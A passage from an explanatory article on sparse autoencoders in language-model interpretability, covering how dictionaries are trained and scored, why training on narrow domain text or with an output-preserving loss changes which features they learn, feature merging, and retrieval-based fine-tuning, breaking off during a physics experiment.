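# Targeted sparse dictionaries: training on behaviour-specific data or on a model's output

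## What a sparse dictionary is and how it can be targeted

To predict the next token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a long series of intermediate vectors. A sparse dictionary rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions from a large fixed set. Researchers hope that each direction represents something a person can name, such as legal language or an open bracket. The most common kind of sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that researchers train after the language model is finished.

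Most SAEs are trained on broad text, similar to the language model's own training data, to reproduce the model's internal vectors as exactly as possible. Someone who wants to understand one behaviour, such as how a model handles chemistry or why it refuses a request, might do better with a dictionary made for that purpose. They can change the text it is trained on or the criterion for a good reconstruction. The question is how much this narrower training helps explain the behaviour and what its drawbacks are.

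### Activations and superposition

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers for each token, called the activation vector. This list has 512 entries in Pythia-70M, a small open model, and 1,024 in Pythia-410M. Researchers most often study the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads from and adds its output to.

Reading the entries, or the model's individual neurons, one at a time mostly fails because single neurons respond to unrelated things. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks.

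A feature here means a direction in activation space that the model represents or uses. A space with $n$ dimensions has room for at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, so if a model has more than $n$ features, some must overlap. Overlapping features interfere with one another, because reading along one feature's direction also picks up a little of the others. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* that overlap is only worthwhile if features are sparse, meaning that each is inactive on most inputs.

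Suppose a model stores two features, with values $f_1$ and $f_2$ that are never negative and usually zero, in the single number $h = f_1 - f_2$. Then $h$ is positive when only the first feature is active and negative when only the second is. So $\max(0, h)$ recovers $f_1$ and $\max(0, -h)$ recovers $f_2$, except on the rare inputs where both features are active. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, state the general result that, for two features in one dimension, the error of this clipped readout vanishes as the features get sparser, while every purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. A dictionary therefore needs some clipping step of its own to undo superposition.

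It is less certain how much of this applies to large models. *Toy Models of Superposition* itself called it "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition, when features at right angles to one another don't line up with the neurons. But a sparse and accurate decomposition of the activations is useful if it turns out to be readable, whether or not the superposition hypothesis is true.

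### Encoding and decoding

Take an activation vector $x$ with $n$ entries. An SAE with $M$ latents, where $M$ is usually much larger than $n$, computes

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder. Each latent has a row in $W_{\text{enc}}$, and the product of that row with $x$, plus a bias, gives the latent a score called the pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these scores to zero. The resulting list $f(x)$ has a few positive entries, which are the strengths of the active latents. The decoder on the right multiplies each active latent's strength by that latent's direction, a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, and adds up the results to give $\hat{x}$, the reconstruction of $x$.

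*Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) reserves "latent" for these learned units and "feature" for whatever the model is thought to represent. This distinction is useful because whether a given latent matches any feature is an empirical question that is often unresolved.

To train the SAE, researchers run the language model over a body of text, collect its activations, and adjust the SAE's weights to minimise

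$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f(x)\|_1.$$

This standard loss adds a sparsity penalty to the squared reconstruction error. The penalty here is the L1 norm, which is the sum of the latents' strengths. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active latents. If there were no penalty, a dictionary with more latents than dimensions could copy its input without decomposing it. Trainers also hold each decoder direction at length one. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by halving every strength and doubling every direction's length, which would leave the reconstructions unchanged.

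Three choices of $\sigma$ are common. A ReLU dictionary sets negative pre-activations to zero, and the L1 penalty pushes weak positive ones down as well. A TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to GPT-4. A JumpReLU dictionary, from *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024), learns a separate threshold for each latent and passes values above it unchanged. Its training loss penalises the number of active latents directly.

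Dictionaries moved away from ReLU because the L1 penalty used with it makes active latents too weak. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a single latent. If the correct strength is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the loss at strength $f$ is $(1 - f)^2 + f$. This is lowest at $f = 1/2$, so the trained latent has half the correct strength, even though $f = 1$ would reconstruct the input perfectly. The L1 penalty grows with strength, but the trainer only wanted to penalise a latent for being active. TopK and JumpReLU avoid this by separating the choice of which latents are active from the estimate of how strong they are.

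### How researchers score a dictionary

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token. Low values give short explanations, but L0 can be too low for the data as well as too high. Shi and colleagues report work in which too low an L0 produced latents that mix correlated features, and too high an L0 allowed degenerate mixtures of another kind. The value of L0 alone does not show whether it suits the data.

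Variance explained measures how well $\hat{x}$ matches $x$. It is one minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the error of always guessing the average activation. Lieberum and colleagues note that the equivalent measure, the fraction of variance unexplained, ignores how the error affects the model's later computation. A direction along which activations vary widely has a large effect on the score, even if no later layer uses it. A dictionary can also reconstruct activations well and still be useless. Gao and colleagues describe the limiting case of an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token, which could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector but would reveal no structure.

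The cross-entropy gap is a more direct measure of behaviour. Researchers splice the dictionary in, running the language model with $\hat{x}$ in place of $x$, and record how much its next-token loss rises. A related test uses the KL divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the model's full next-token predictions with and without the dictionary, whereas cross-entropy uses only the probability of the token that actually came next. Gaps at different places in the model are hard to compare. Lieberum and colleagues found consistently larger gaps in the residual stream than at the outputs of single sublayers, although the unexplained variance was roughly similar. The gap is also an average over the test text, so a failure confined to a rare behaviour barely changes it.

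Many papers convert the gap into a percentage called loss recovered. In the definition that Rajamanoharan and colleagues give in their work on Gated SAEs, it is

$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{CE}(\text{SAE}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})}{\mathrm{CE}(\text{zero}) - \mathrm{CE}(\text{original})},$$

where CE is the model's average next-token loss with the SAE spliced in, with the activation untouched, or with the activation replaced by zeros. An SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0% and a perfect one scores 100%. The trouble is the zero-ablation baseline. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, which makes the denominator very large and almost any dictionary look good. Gao and colleagues' SAE with 16 million latents recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by this formula. By their own preferred yardstick, the spliced model did about as well as a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining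 compute. Both figures describe the same dictionary, and the second is much the more informative. Some researchers replace the activation with its average instead of with zeros, and their percentages are not comparable with the zero-ablation kind.

A latent is dead if it never activates over some long stretch of text, which Gao and colleagues set at 10 million tokens, and live otherwise. Dead latents are a large practical problem. Of the 34 million latents in a dictionary that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, only about 12 million were live. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die without countermeasures, and 7% die in their largest dictionary with them. Whether a latent counts as dead also depends on the sample. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark on synthetic data, found that many latents it had counted as dead did activate, but too rarely to show up in the counting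 window. This matters more than usual for a targeted dictionary, since a latent that is dead on web pages could be live on chemistry papers, though being live doesn't guarantee that it is useful.

The last common measure is how well a latent makes sense to a reader. Cunningham and colleagues describe a procedure that OpenAI researchers devised for neurons. A language model is given passages on which the latent is active and writes a description. It then uses only that description to predict the latent's activity on other passages, and the correlation between predicted and actual activity is the automated interpretability score. In their examples, a latent described as marking the letter "W" and words that begin with it scored 0.55, and one described as marking legal terms and court cases scored 0.19.

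These scores can be high even when a description is too broad. Gao and colleagues cite a unit that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet the description "every instance of *stop*" still scored highly. Shi and colleagues review a control experiment that reveals a worse problem. Researchers froze part of an SAE at its random starting values, trained the rest as usual, and obtained interpretability scores of 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained dictionaries. A high score is therefore weak evidence that training has found the model's own features. A good description of when a latent is active also doesn't establish that the model uses it. Establishing this requires an intervention, such as removing the latent and observing the output.

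### The two choices a trainer makes

Training a dictionary requires choosing a text and a loss. The text matters because a dictionary can only learn directions that its training activations contain, and it is more likely to learn common ones. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) predicts that larger dictionaries recover a growing share of the features, starting with the most common. The choice of loss affects which directions take priority. Squared error ranks them by their size in the activations, which can differ from their effect on the text the model generates.

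Crossing the two choices gives four combinations:

| | Loss: reconstruct the activation | Loss: preserve the model's output |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad text** | Gemma Scope | End-to-end SAE |
| **Narrow text** | SAE Boost | No established name |

Gemma Scope is the standard example of a general dictionary. It is an open suite of more than 400 SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens of text similar to the Gemma models' own training data. Producing the suite took over a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which is why most researchers start from a ready-made general dictionary. Google has since released Gemma Scope 2 for the Gemma 3 models.

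SAE Boost, from *Teach Old SAEs New Domain Tricks with Boosting* (2025), leaves a general dictionary unchanged and trains a second one on what the first fails to reconstruct in a chosen domain. The paper's domains were chemistry, Russian text and UN debates. Dan Braun and colleagues introduced the end-to-end SAE in 2024. They kept the broad training text but changed the loss so that training minimises the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the dictionary spliced in.

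No well-known method fills the remaining cell, which combines narrow text with an output loss. Shu and colleagues' survey lists end-to-end SAEs and "specialized" SAEs, which target a chosen domain, as separate training strategies and has no entry for a combination. The missing entry only reflects how methods have been named, and there is no technical obstacle to combining the two.

Real dictionaries also fall between the cells. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026), a paper on steering the style of chat models, trained its SAEs on a mix of roughly 35% chat, 64% general pretraining text and 1% examples of misaligned behaviour. Whether that mix is broad or narrow depends on the behaviour being studied. *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning* (2026) is near the narrow end, with an SAE trained only on reasoning prompts. This SAE has 256 latents for activations with 1,024 entries,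 so it is not overcomplete. Having so few latents would make little sense for a dictionary meant to cover everything a model represents.

The loss can also depend on the model's output to varying degrees. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (Karvonen, 2025) trains on reconstruction first and uses the model's output only in a short final phase. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) applies an output loss only at the last layer and trains each earlier dictionary to predict the latents of the next one.

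Higher explained variance on the target data is not enough to show that a targeted dictionary is useful. An SAE trained on chemistry text should explain more variance on such text than a general SAE of the same size, but the improvement could come from latents for chemical concepts the general dictionary lacked, or merely from a closer fit to the vocabulary and formatting of chemistry papers. A targeted dictionary is useful for explaining a behaviour if it contains a latent that tracks the behaviour, changes it under intervention, and has no equivalent in a general dictionary at a similar L0. The drawbacks are worse reconstruction of everything outside the target, and latents that fail to reappear when someone repeats the training or uses new text.

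## Why a general dictionary can leave out what matters for a behaviour

A general dictionary has a fixed number of latents, and it is trained to minimise its average loss over broad text. A feature gets its own latent only if that lowers the average loss more than using the latent for something else would. A feature that is decisive for one behaviour may not get its own latent, either because it is too rare in the training text or because it is small in the activations compared with its effect on the model's output.

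### Rare features remove little error

Suppose an activation is a sum of orthogonal features, and one of them is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens, each time with size $m$. If no latent represents this feature, each token on which it is active adds $m^2$ to the squared error. A latent dedicated to it therefore reduces the average error per token by about $p\,m^2$. If the number of latents is fixed and training finds something close to the best dictionary, the latents go to the features with the largest $p\,m^2$. A feature a thousand times rarer than another has to be about 32 times as large to have the same $p\,m^2$.

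*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), Anthropic's study of Claude 3 Sonnet, measured this effect in dictionaries with about 1, 4 and 34 million latents. Templeton and colleagues looked for latents specific to individual chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, with 100 to 200 concepts in each category. Elements that appear often in the text almost always had a latent, and those that appear rarely did not. In all three dictionaries, a concept had a 50% chance of having its own latent when its frequency was slightly below one divided by the number of live latents. Templeton and colleagues estimated that a concept seen once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with on the order of a billion live latents. Their largest dictionary had about 12 million, so the estimate extrapolates the trend to a dictionary roughly eighty times larger.

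The rule would make sense if concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item is about $1/n$ as frequent as the most common one. In a dictionary with $N$ live latents, the last feature to get a latent would be roughly the $N$th most common, with a frequency proportional to $1/N$. Templeton and colleagues only speculate about this link. They also point out that if a feature has to appear a fixed number of times in the training text to be learned, the text has to grow in proportion to the number of latents.

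This is the main reason for training on narrow text. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens of web text might appear once in ten thousand tokens of a specialised corpus. If the same rule held there, a dictionary with tens of thousands of live latents would be enough.

The Anthropic data could not settle whether it does hold there, because the dictionaries' training text closely resembled Sonnet's own. A concept that was rare for the dictionary was therefore also rare for the model. A model may represent rare concepts weakly, in which case both $m$ and $p$ are small, and adding examples raises only $p$. Researchers can separate the two effects by keeping the model fixed and changing the dictionary's text, as they do when they fine-tune a dictionary for tail concepts, which are rare in its original training text.

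Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Sonnet could list them all. But a dictionary without a latent for a concept can still represent it through a combination of broader latents. In their example, a latent for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York state would together pick out New York City. The combination would be adequate for reconstructing the activation, but awkward for someone who wants to find or switch off the concept with a single latent.

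### Equal errors can have unequal effects

The second argument concerns the loss and would apply even if every feature were equally common. Let $P_x$ be the model's next-token predictions when the activation is $x$, and suppose that a reconstruction misses $x$ by a small error $\varepsilon$. The KL divergence between the predictions with and without the error is zero at $\varepsilon = 0$ and can never be negative. It is therefore flat at that point, like the bottom of a bowl, and the first term that remains in its expansion is the quadratic one:

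$$D_{\text{KL}}(P_x \,\|\, P_{x+\varepsilon}) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\varepsilon^\top F\,\varepsilon, \qquad F = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_x}\!\left[g_y\,g_y^\top\right], \qquad g_y = \nabla_x \log P_x(y).$$

Here $g_y$ is the gradient of token $y$'s log-probability with respect to the activation. The Fisher information matrix $F$ is the average of $g_y g_y^\top$ over the model's own predictions. An error of length $r$ along a unit direction $d$ changes the output by about $\tfrac12 r^2\,d^\top F d$, so $d^\top F d$ measures how sensitive the output is to that direction. Squared error counts only $r^2$, as if the output were equally sensitive to every direction.

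This expansion is standard. *Resting Neurons, Active Insights* (2025), a paper on running models with many activations set to zero, derives it for errors in the model's final scores. *Optimal Formats for Weight Quantisation* (2025) uses it for errors in a model's weights, and keeps only the diagonal of $F$ because computing the full matrix is intractable. For an activation with 1,024 entries, $F$ has about a million entries and differs from token to token. The approximation also holds only for small errors, and the error from leaving out a strongly active feature may not be small.

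Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, measured how much sensitivity varies by adding random vectors to the outputs of the MLP layers of GPT-2 and other models and recording the change in next-token loss. The length of the added vector correlated only weakly with the change. A perturbation's effect varied by up to three orders of magnitude with its direction. Multiplying the perturbation by the gradient of the loss predicted the change much better, especially for small perturbations and in later layers. This gradient is $-g_y$, where $y$ is the token that actually came next, and $F$ is built from the same gradients.

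Sensitivity therefore varies a great deal. For the argument to hold, some of the features a behaviour depends on must also be small in the activations, so that a general dictionary would leave them out in favour of larger, less influential ones. Olmo and colleagues give this as their reason for using gradients in SAE training, but tests with random perturbations can't establish it, because these perturbations aren't features.

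### An invented example with three features

A made-up example shows how the two arguments interact. Suppose a model has three features at right angles, and the dictionary has room for one latent, with no bias and no sparsity penalty. Feature A is common and large but has little influence on the output. It is active on 10% of tokens, with squared size 4 and sensitivity 0.01. Feature B is active on 5% of tokens, with squared size 1 and sensitivity 0.5. Feature C belongs to a special domain and is active on 0.01% of tokens in broad text and 20% in the domain, with squared size 4 and sensitivity 0.5. A and B are each as common in the domain as in broad text.

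A latent for a feature removes $p\,m^2$ of reconstruction error. To get the output change it removes, multiply this by the sensitivity. (The factor of ½ is left out because it is the same for all three, and errors along different features are assumed not to interact.)

| Feature | Broad text: error removed | Broad text: output change removed | Domain text: error removed | Domain text: output change removed |
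|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | **0.40** | 0.004 | 0.40 | 0.004 |
| B | 0.05 | **0.025** | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| C | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | **0.80** | **0.40** |

On broad text, the latent represents A if training minimises reconstruction error, and B if it minimises the change in the model's output. On domain text, it represents C under either loss. The two methods solve different problems, because domain text makes rare features common, while an output loss lowers the rank of features that are large but have little effect on the output.

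Training on narrow text and training with an output loss are not good substitutes for each other. An output loss on broad text would assign the latent to C only if C's sensitivity were above 62.5, which is 125 times B's. Narrow text with the usual loss can also miss C. Suppose the domain's documents share a formatting feature that is active on half the tokens, with squared size 4 and sensitivity 0.001. On domain text, a latent for this feature removes 2.0 of reconstruction error, compared with 0.80 for C, so the usual loss assigns the latent to formatting. The same latent removes only 0.002 of the output change, compared with 0.40 for C, so an output loss would still assign the latent to C.

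The two changes can also reinforce each other. If a trainer mixes domain text into broad text and there is no formatting feature, C overtakes A on reconstruction error once about half the mix is domain text. Under the output loss, C overtakes B at about 6% domain text. The exact figures apply only to this example, but they suggest that a trainer who uses an output loss may be able to keep much more general text in the mix.

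Sensitivity also differs between tokens, which the example leaves out. A direction that matters for refusing a request might have almost no effect on the next token of a news article. In an output loss on broad text, that direction would then have a low average sensitivity as well as a low frequency.

### Dictionary errors compared with random errors

If squared error is a poor guide to what matters, the errors of trained dictionaries might be unusually harmful. An early test on GPT-2 small seemed to find that they are. It replaced residual-stream activations with their SAE reconstructions and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original. Over 2 million tokens, the reconstructions changed the model's predictions about 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, as measured by KL divergence. The ratio stayed above 2 when only one token's activation was replaced,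 so errors building up across the context don't explain the difference. Many reconstructions did about as much harm as a random error of the same size, but many others did far more.

Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, traced most of the gap to the use of random points as the comparison. Those points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and errors along those directions change the model's output more. Lee and Heimersheim therefore drew pairs of artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and used the difference within each pair as the direction of the error. At layer 6, these errors did nearly as much damage as SAE errors of the same size. Differences between pairs of real activations gave similar results. However, the match varied considerably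 between layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

The corrected comparison still supports the premise that errors of equal size can differ in effect, since errors shaped like real activations did more damage than errors in arbitrary directions. But it removes most of the evidence that SAE training produces especially harmful errors. An SAE error looks roughly like the difference between two ordinary activations, as one would expect if the dictionary dropped a fairly typical mix of features.

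A second result in the same paper doesn't fit the importance argument well. Lee and Heimersheim took latents that were inactive on a passage and pushed the activation along their directions. If an output loss finds more influential features, latents from end-to-end SAEs should have had stronger effects than those from ordinary SAEs. At an L0 of about 30, latents from the basic end-to-end SAE had the weakest effects of the three types tested. Those from a variant that also matches later activations had effects closer to the ordinary SAE's. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that basic end-to-end latents point more evenly in all directions, and they caution that comparing the types at equal L0 may be unfair. The experiment also added latents where they were inactive, while the importance argument is more closely about removing latents where they are active.

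Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the errors of ready-made SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They found that a linear function of the original activation could predict about half of the error vector. When they spliced in reconstructions with each part of the error separately, the predictable and unpredictable parts both raised the model's loss in proportion to their size, so at this coarse level the size of an error was a fair guide to its effect.

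Engels and colleagues also found that, in the middle layers they studied, the unpredictable part of the error stayed about the same size as dictionaries grew wider at a fixed L0, while the predictable part shrank. They infer that the features a dictionary has yet to learn are mostly in the predictable part. New SAEs trained on the unpredictable part alone reconstructed it worse and had less interpretable latents. Some of what a general dictionary misses may therefore not be rare features that it could learn from better data. This may be a problem for add-on dictionaries, which take the whole of a general dictionary's error as their training target.

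### Formal languages and a causal term in the loss

Researchers don't know which features an ordinary language model uses, so they can't check an SAE's features against the right answer. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, avoided part of this problem by training small transformers on text generated from known grammars. The three languages were matched brackets of two types, arithmetic expressions with the operator written first, and simple English sentences with a subject, verb and object. Each model had two blocks of layers, and over 99% of the strings it generated were valid. The SAEs took the output of the first block as input.

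Training on reconstruction produced latents that fitted the grammars well, but forcing two of them to different values gave no control over the model's output. One was active only on adjectives. The other, in the arithmetic language, was active exactly when one more expression would complete the sequence. If the model used this latent as a counter, forcing it to a high or low value should change how many more expressions the model wrote. But four partial sequences that needed 4, 1, 2 and 8 more expressions got exactly that number at every setting. Forcing the adjective latent to various values in the English model also had essentially no visible effect on the text.

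Menon and colleagues then added a causal term to the loss. Let $g(l)$ be the scores that the model gives to possible next tokens when the decoder receives latent values $l$. For each token in a sequence, with latent values $l_1$, training finds the token in the same sequence with the most similar values, $l_2$. It draws a random mixing weight $w$ between 0 and 1 and penalises the squared difference between

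$$g\big(w\,l_1 + (1-w)\,l_2\big) \quad\text{and}\quad w\,g(l_1) + (1-w)\,g(l_2).$$

When the penalty is low, moving the latents partway from one token to another also moves the output partway. Simply rewarding latents with large effects, which this term doesn't do, could produce latents that disrupt the output without representing anything in particular.

With this term, the English SAEs had latents for adjectives, verbs and adverbs that did change the model's behaviour. In this grammar only a noun can follow an adjective, and forcing the adjective latent shifted the generated text in line with that rule. The share of grammatical sentences fell sharply once the shift became large.

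No such latents appeared for nouns, pronouns or conjunctions, or in the other two languages. Menon and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which is zero if $g$ is linear and so favours latents whose effect on the output is close to linear. In this grammar, what can follow an adjective, verb or adverb is the same wherever the word appears, but what can follow a noun depends on whether the noun is the subject or the object. The model needs its attention layers, which are far from linear, to distinguish the two. Brackets and arithmetic depend on keeping count, which also involves attention.

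These experiments are the clearest case for using the model's output in training, because the same kind of latent went from inert to effective when the loss changed. They also show that a training objective can create a new blind spot. A causal loss that systematically misses whatever depends on context would be a poor tool for studying a behaviour like refusal, which depends on the whole request. But this penalty is only one of many possible output losses, and an ordinary end-to-end loss has no explicit preference for linear effects.

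### How narrow text merges features

However, a dictionary trained on narrow text may fail to separate some features. It can learn that two features are separate only if the text sometimes shows one without the other, which may rarely happen in a narrow domain. In chemistry papers, for instance, a feature for chemical names might nearly always be active together with one for formal scientific prose.

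A calculation with two features shows the effect. Let the features be at right angles, each with size 1, and let the dictionary have one latent and no bias. Suppose the first feature is active alone on 20% of tokens, both are active on 5%, and the second is never active alone. If the latent's direction makes an angle $\theta$ with the first feature, the error it removes per token is

$$0.20\cos^2\theta + 0.05\,(\cos\theta + \sin\theta)^2.$$

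A latent that represents the first feature exactly has $\theta = 0$ and removes 0.250. The best latent has an angle of about 13 degrees and removes 0.262. It contains about 0.24 units of the second feature for each unit of the first. If, in a narrow domain, the first feature is active alone on 1% of tokens and both are active on 20%, the best angle is about 44 degrees, so the latent is an almost even blend of the two features.

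In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained one-latent SAEs on artificial data with the first set of frequencies. In both the encoder and the decoder, the latent contained about a quarter as much of the second feature as of the first, close to the calculated value. They call this mixing feature hedging. A stronger sparsity penalty didn't prevent it, because the second feature never occurred without the first, so including it didn't make the latent active more often. When the second feature sometimes occurred alone but was still more common alongside the first, a strong enough penalty did prevent the mixing. When the two features tended not to occur together, the latent contained a negative amount of the second.

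When features were partially correlated, SAEs with a latent for each feature learned the true features, so partial correlation is mainly a problem for dictionaries with too few latents. Features that always occur together are harder to separate, because extra latents don't help. One latent halfway between the two reconstructs their sum perfectly with a strength of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. Two separate latents need a total strength of 2, so the merged latent has a lower L1 penalty, and under TopK it uses one of the $k$ places instead of two. An output loss can't separate the features either, because the merged latent leaves the activation, and hence the output, unchanged. Output losses have this problem more widely, since many different dictionaries can give the same output.

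When the first feature occurs alone in broad text outside the domain, the merged latent reconstructs it as half of each feature, and the squared error is half the feature's squared size. Even inside the domain, if switching off the latent stops a behaviour, the experimenter can't tell which of the two features was responsible.

A dictionary can also lack a latent for a feature that is present on nearly every token of the domain. The decoder adds the same bias vector to every reconstruction, so the bias can represent a constant part of the activation without any latent. Suppose a feature of size $m$ is active on a fraction $p$ of tokens and has no latent. If the bias contributes $b$ along the feature's direction, the expected squared error is $p(m-b)^2 + (1-p)b^2$. The minimum is $p(1-p)m^2$, at $b = pm$, so adding a dedicated latent can reduce the error by at most that amount. For rare features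 this is close to $p\,m^2$, the error with no bias, but it falls to zero as $p$ approaches 1.

Chanin and colleagues saw the bias do this in their simplest experiment, with two independent features and one latent. The latent learned the first feature correctly. The second feature had size 1 and was active on 20% of tokens, and the bias learned its direction with size 0.2. In a corpus of only chemistry papers, a feature for chemistry as a subject might be active almost everywhere. The dictionary would then need no latent for it, even though it is the feature that best distinguishes the domain from other text.

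When L0 is too low, mixing features together can even improve an SAE's reconstruction. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generated data from 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average, and trained an SAE with an L0 of 5. It learned mixed latents and had a mean squared error of 2.73. A dictionary of the exact true features had an error of 4.88 at the same L0, so selecting by reconstruction error would have rejected the correct dictionary. They also prove that when L0 is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. The right L0 depends on how many features are active in the training text, so a value suited to web pages may be wrong for a specialised corpus, and comparing a general dictionary with a specialised one at equal L0 can put one of them at a disadvantage.

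This merging also appears in SAEs for real models. Chanin and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with widths from 128 to 65,536 latents, then added 64 new latents to each and continued training. If the old latents had contained parts of other features, they should shift along the new latents' directions as the new latents take over those features. They shifted more than chance would explain at every width, and far more in dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer. Targeted dictionaries are often small, so they are at risk of merging features. But a narrow domain also has fewer features to represent, and we can't tell from measurements on broad text which effect is larger. Mixing some general text into the training data would supply examples in which the features occur separately, but it would also make the domain's features rarer again.

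Toy models can show that a training method fails under stated conditions, but not how often real models meet those conditions. Their designers choose the features and how often they occur together, and usually place them at right angles to each other. In a language model all of this is unknown, so it is hard to tell whether a latent in a chemistry dictionary merges two features or matches a single feature that the model uses. Menon and colleagues use formal languages, which are too uniform to test one benefit of narrow text. They cite earlier work in which the full variety of natural text makes interpretable features much harder to identify, and restricting the data to one task helps, but their grammars don't reproduce this difficulty.

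An invented example also cannot show that a given behaviour depends on a feature like C. The behaviour might instead depend on a particular combination of common features. A general dictionary would then already have the latents needed to explain it, and training a targeted one would add little.

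## Fine-tuning a dictionary on retrieved text

A concept that is rare in web text may still appear on thousands of web pages. Someone with a few examples of it can search for those pages and train a dictionary on them. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) do this in *Decoding Dark Matter*. They take a general dictionary and a small sample of text from a domain, retrieve millions of tokens of similar text, and continue training the dictionary on that text. They call the result a Specialized Sparse Autoencoder. The language model doesn't change, so any improvement comes from the dictionary's training.

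### Three ways to search

The sample, called the seed set, can be small. The physics seed set had 9,200 tokens, about the length of one research paper. The method then searches the language model's pretraining corpus for related text. For Google's Gemma-2b, Muhamed and colleagues searched OpenWebText, a public collection of about 8 million web documents. The general dictionary had also been trained on OpenWebText, so retrieval mostly changed how often each kind of text appeared in training and added little new text.

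They compared three retrieval methods. BM25 treats the seed set as a query and scores each document by how often it contains the query's words, giving more credit for rare words and adjusting for the document's length. A relevant document scores badly if it uses different vocabulary.

Contriever, a neural network with about 100 million parameters, uses dense retrieval to match passages by meaning. It converts each passage into a vector and ranks passages by the cosine similarity between their vectors and those of the seed set. A passage can score highly without sharing any technical terms with the seed set.

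The third method, TracIn, depends on the dictionary as well as the text. Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, designed it to measure how much a training example influenced a model's prediction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, derives it from a single training step. Suppose a dictionary has weights $w$, and one step on a passage $z$ with learning rate $\eta$ changes them to $w' = w - \eta\,\nabla L_w(z)$. The loss on the seed text $z'$ then changes by approximately

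$$L_{w'}(z') - L_w(z') \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_w(z)\cdot\nabla L_w(z').$$

If the dot product of the two gradients is positive, training on $z$ lowers the loss on $z'$. The original method adds up these products over checkpoints saved during training. Muhamed and colleagues compute the product once, with the general dictionary's weights:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z') = \nabla L_w(z)\cdot\nabla L_w(z').$$

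Here $L_w$ is the dictionary's standard loss. For a token with reconstruction error $r$ and latent strengths $f$, the gradient of this loss with respect to the decoder matrix is $-2\,r f^\top$. The decoder's contribution to the score for two tokens is therefore $4\,(r\cdot r')(f\cdot f')$, where $r'$ and $f'$ belong to the second token. This is large when the dictionary makes similar errors on both tokens while using the same latents. TracIn therefore favours text on which the general dictionary makes errors similar to those it makes on the seed text. BM25 and Contriever do not take into account what the dictionary can already reconstruct.

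The score also grows with the size of the gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) cites earlier work in which this gave outliers with very large gradients too much credit. TracIn also needs a gradient for every candidate passage. Muhamed and colleagues first cut the corpus to 1% with BM25 or Contriever, then used TracIn to rerank that 1%.

In the version of their paper published in 2025, Muhamed and colleagues estimate that indexing the corpus for retrieval with Contriever takes two hours on one GPU and costs about $5, while training a dictionary for Gemma-2b from scratch costs about $200. But fine-tuning needs a general dictionary to start from, so most of the saving depends on someone having already published one.

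### The physics experiment

The general dictionary had 16,384 latents and reconstructed the residual stream at one layer of Gemma-2b. For each retrieval method, Muhamed and colleagues collected 13.9 million tokens from OpenWebText and fine-tuned the dictionary for 1,000 steps. At the stated 4,096 tokens per step, fine-tuning would have used about 4.1 million tokens, less than a third of the retrieved text.

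As a control for the effect of further training, they fine-tuned the same dictionary on OpenWebText as a whole. They trained each version with eight L1 penalty strengths and three random seeds. They then spliced the dictionaries into the model and compared its perplexity (the exponential of the average next-token loss, so lower is better) at L0 values from 60 to 140.

One test set contained 4.8 million tokens from physics papers like those in the seed set. The other contained 700,000 tokens of physics questions, explanations and problem-solving instructions, which cover the same subject in a different format. A dictionary that had only adapted to the layout of research papers should do well on the first set and badly on the second.

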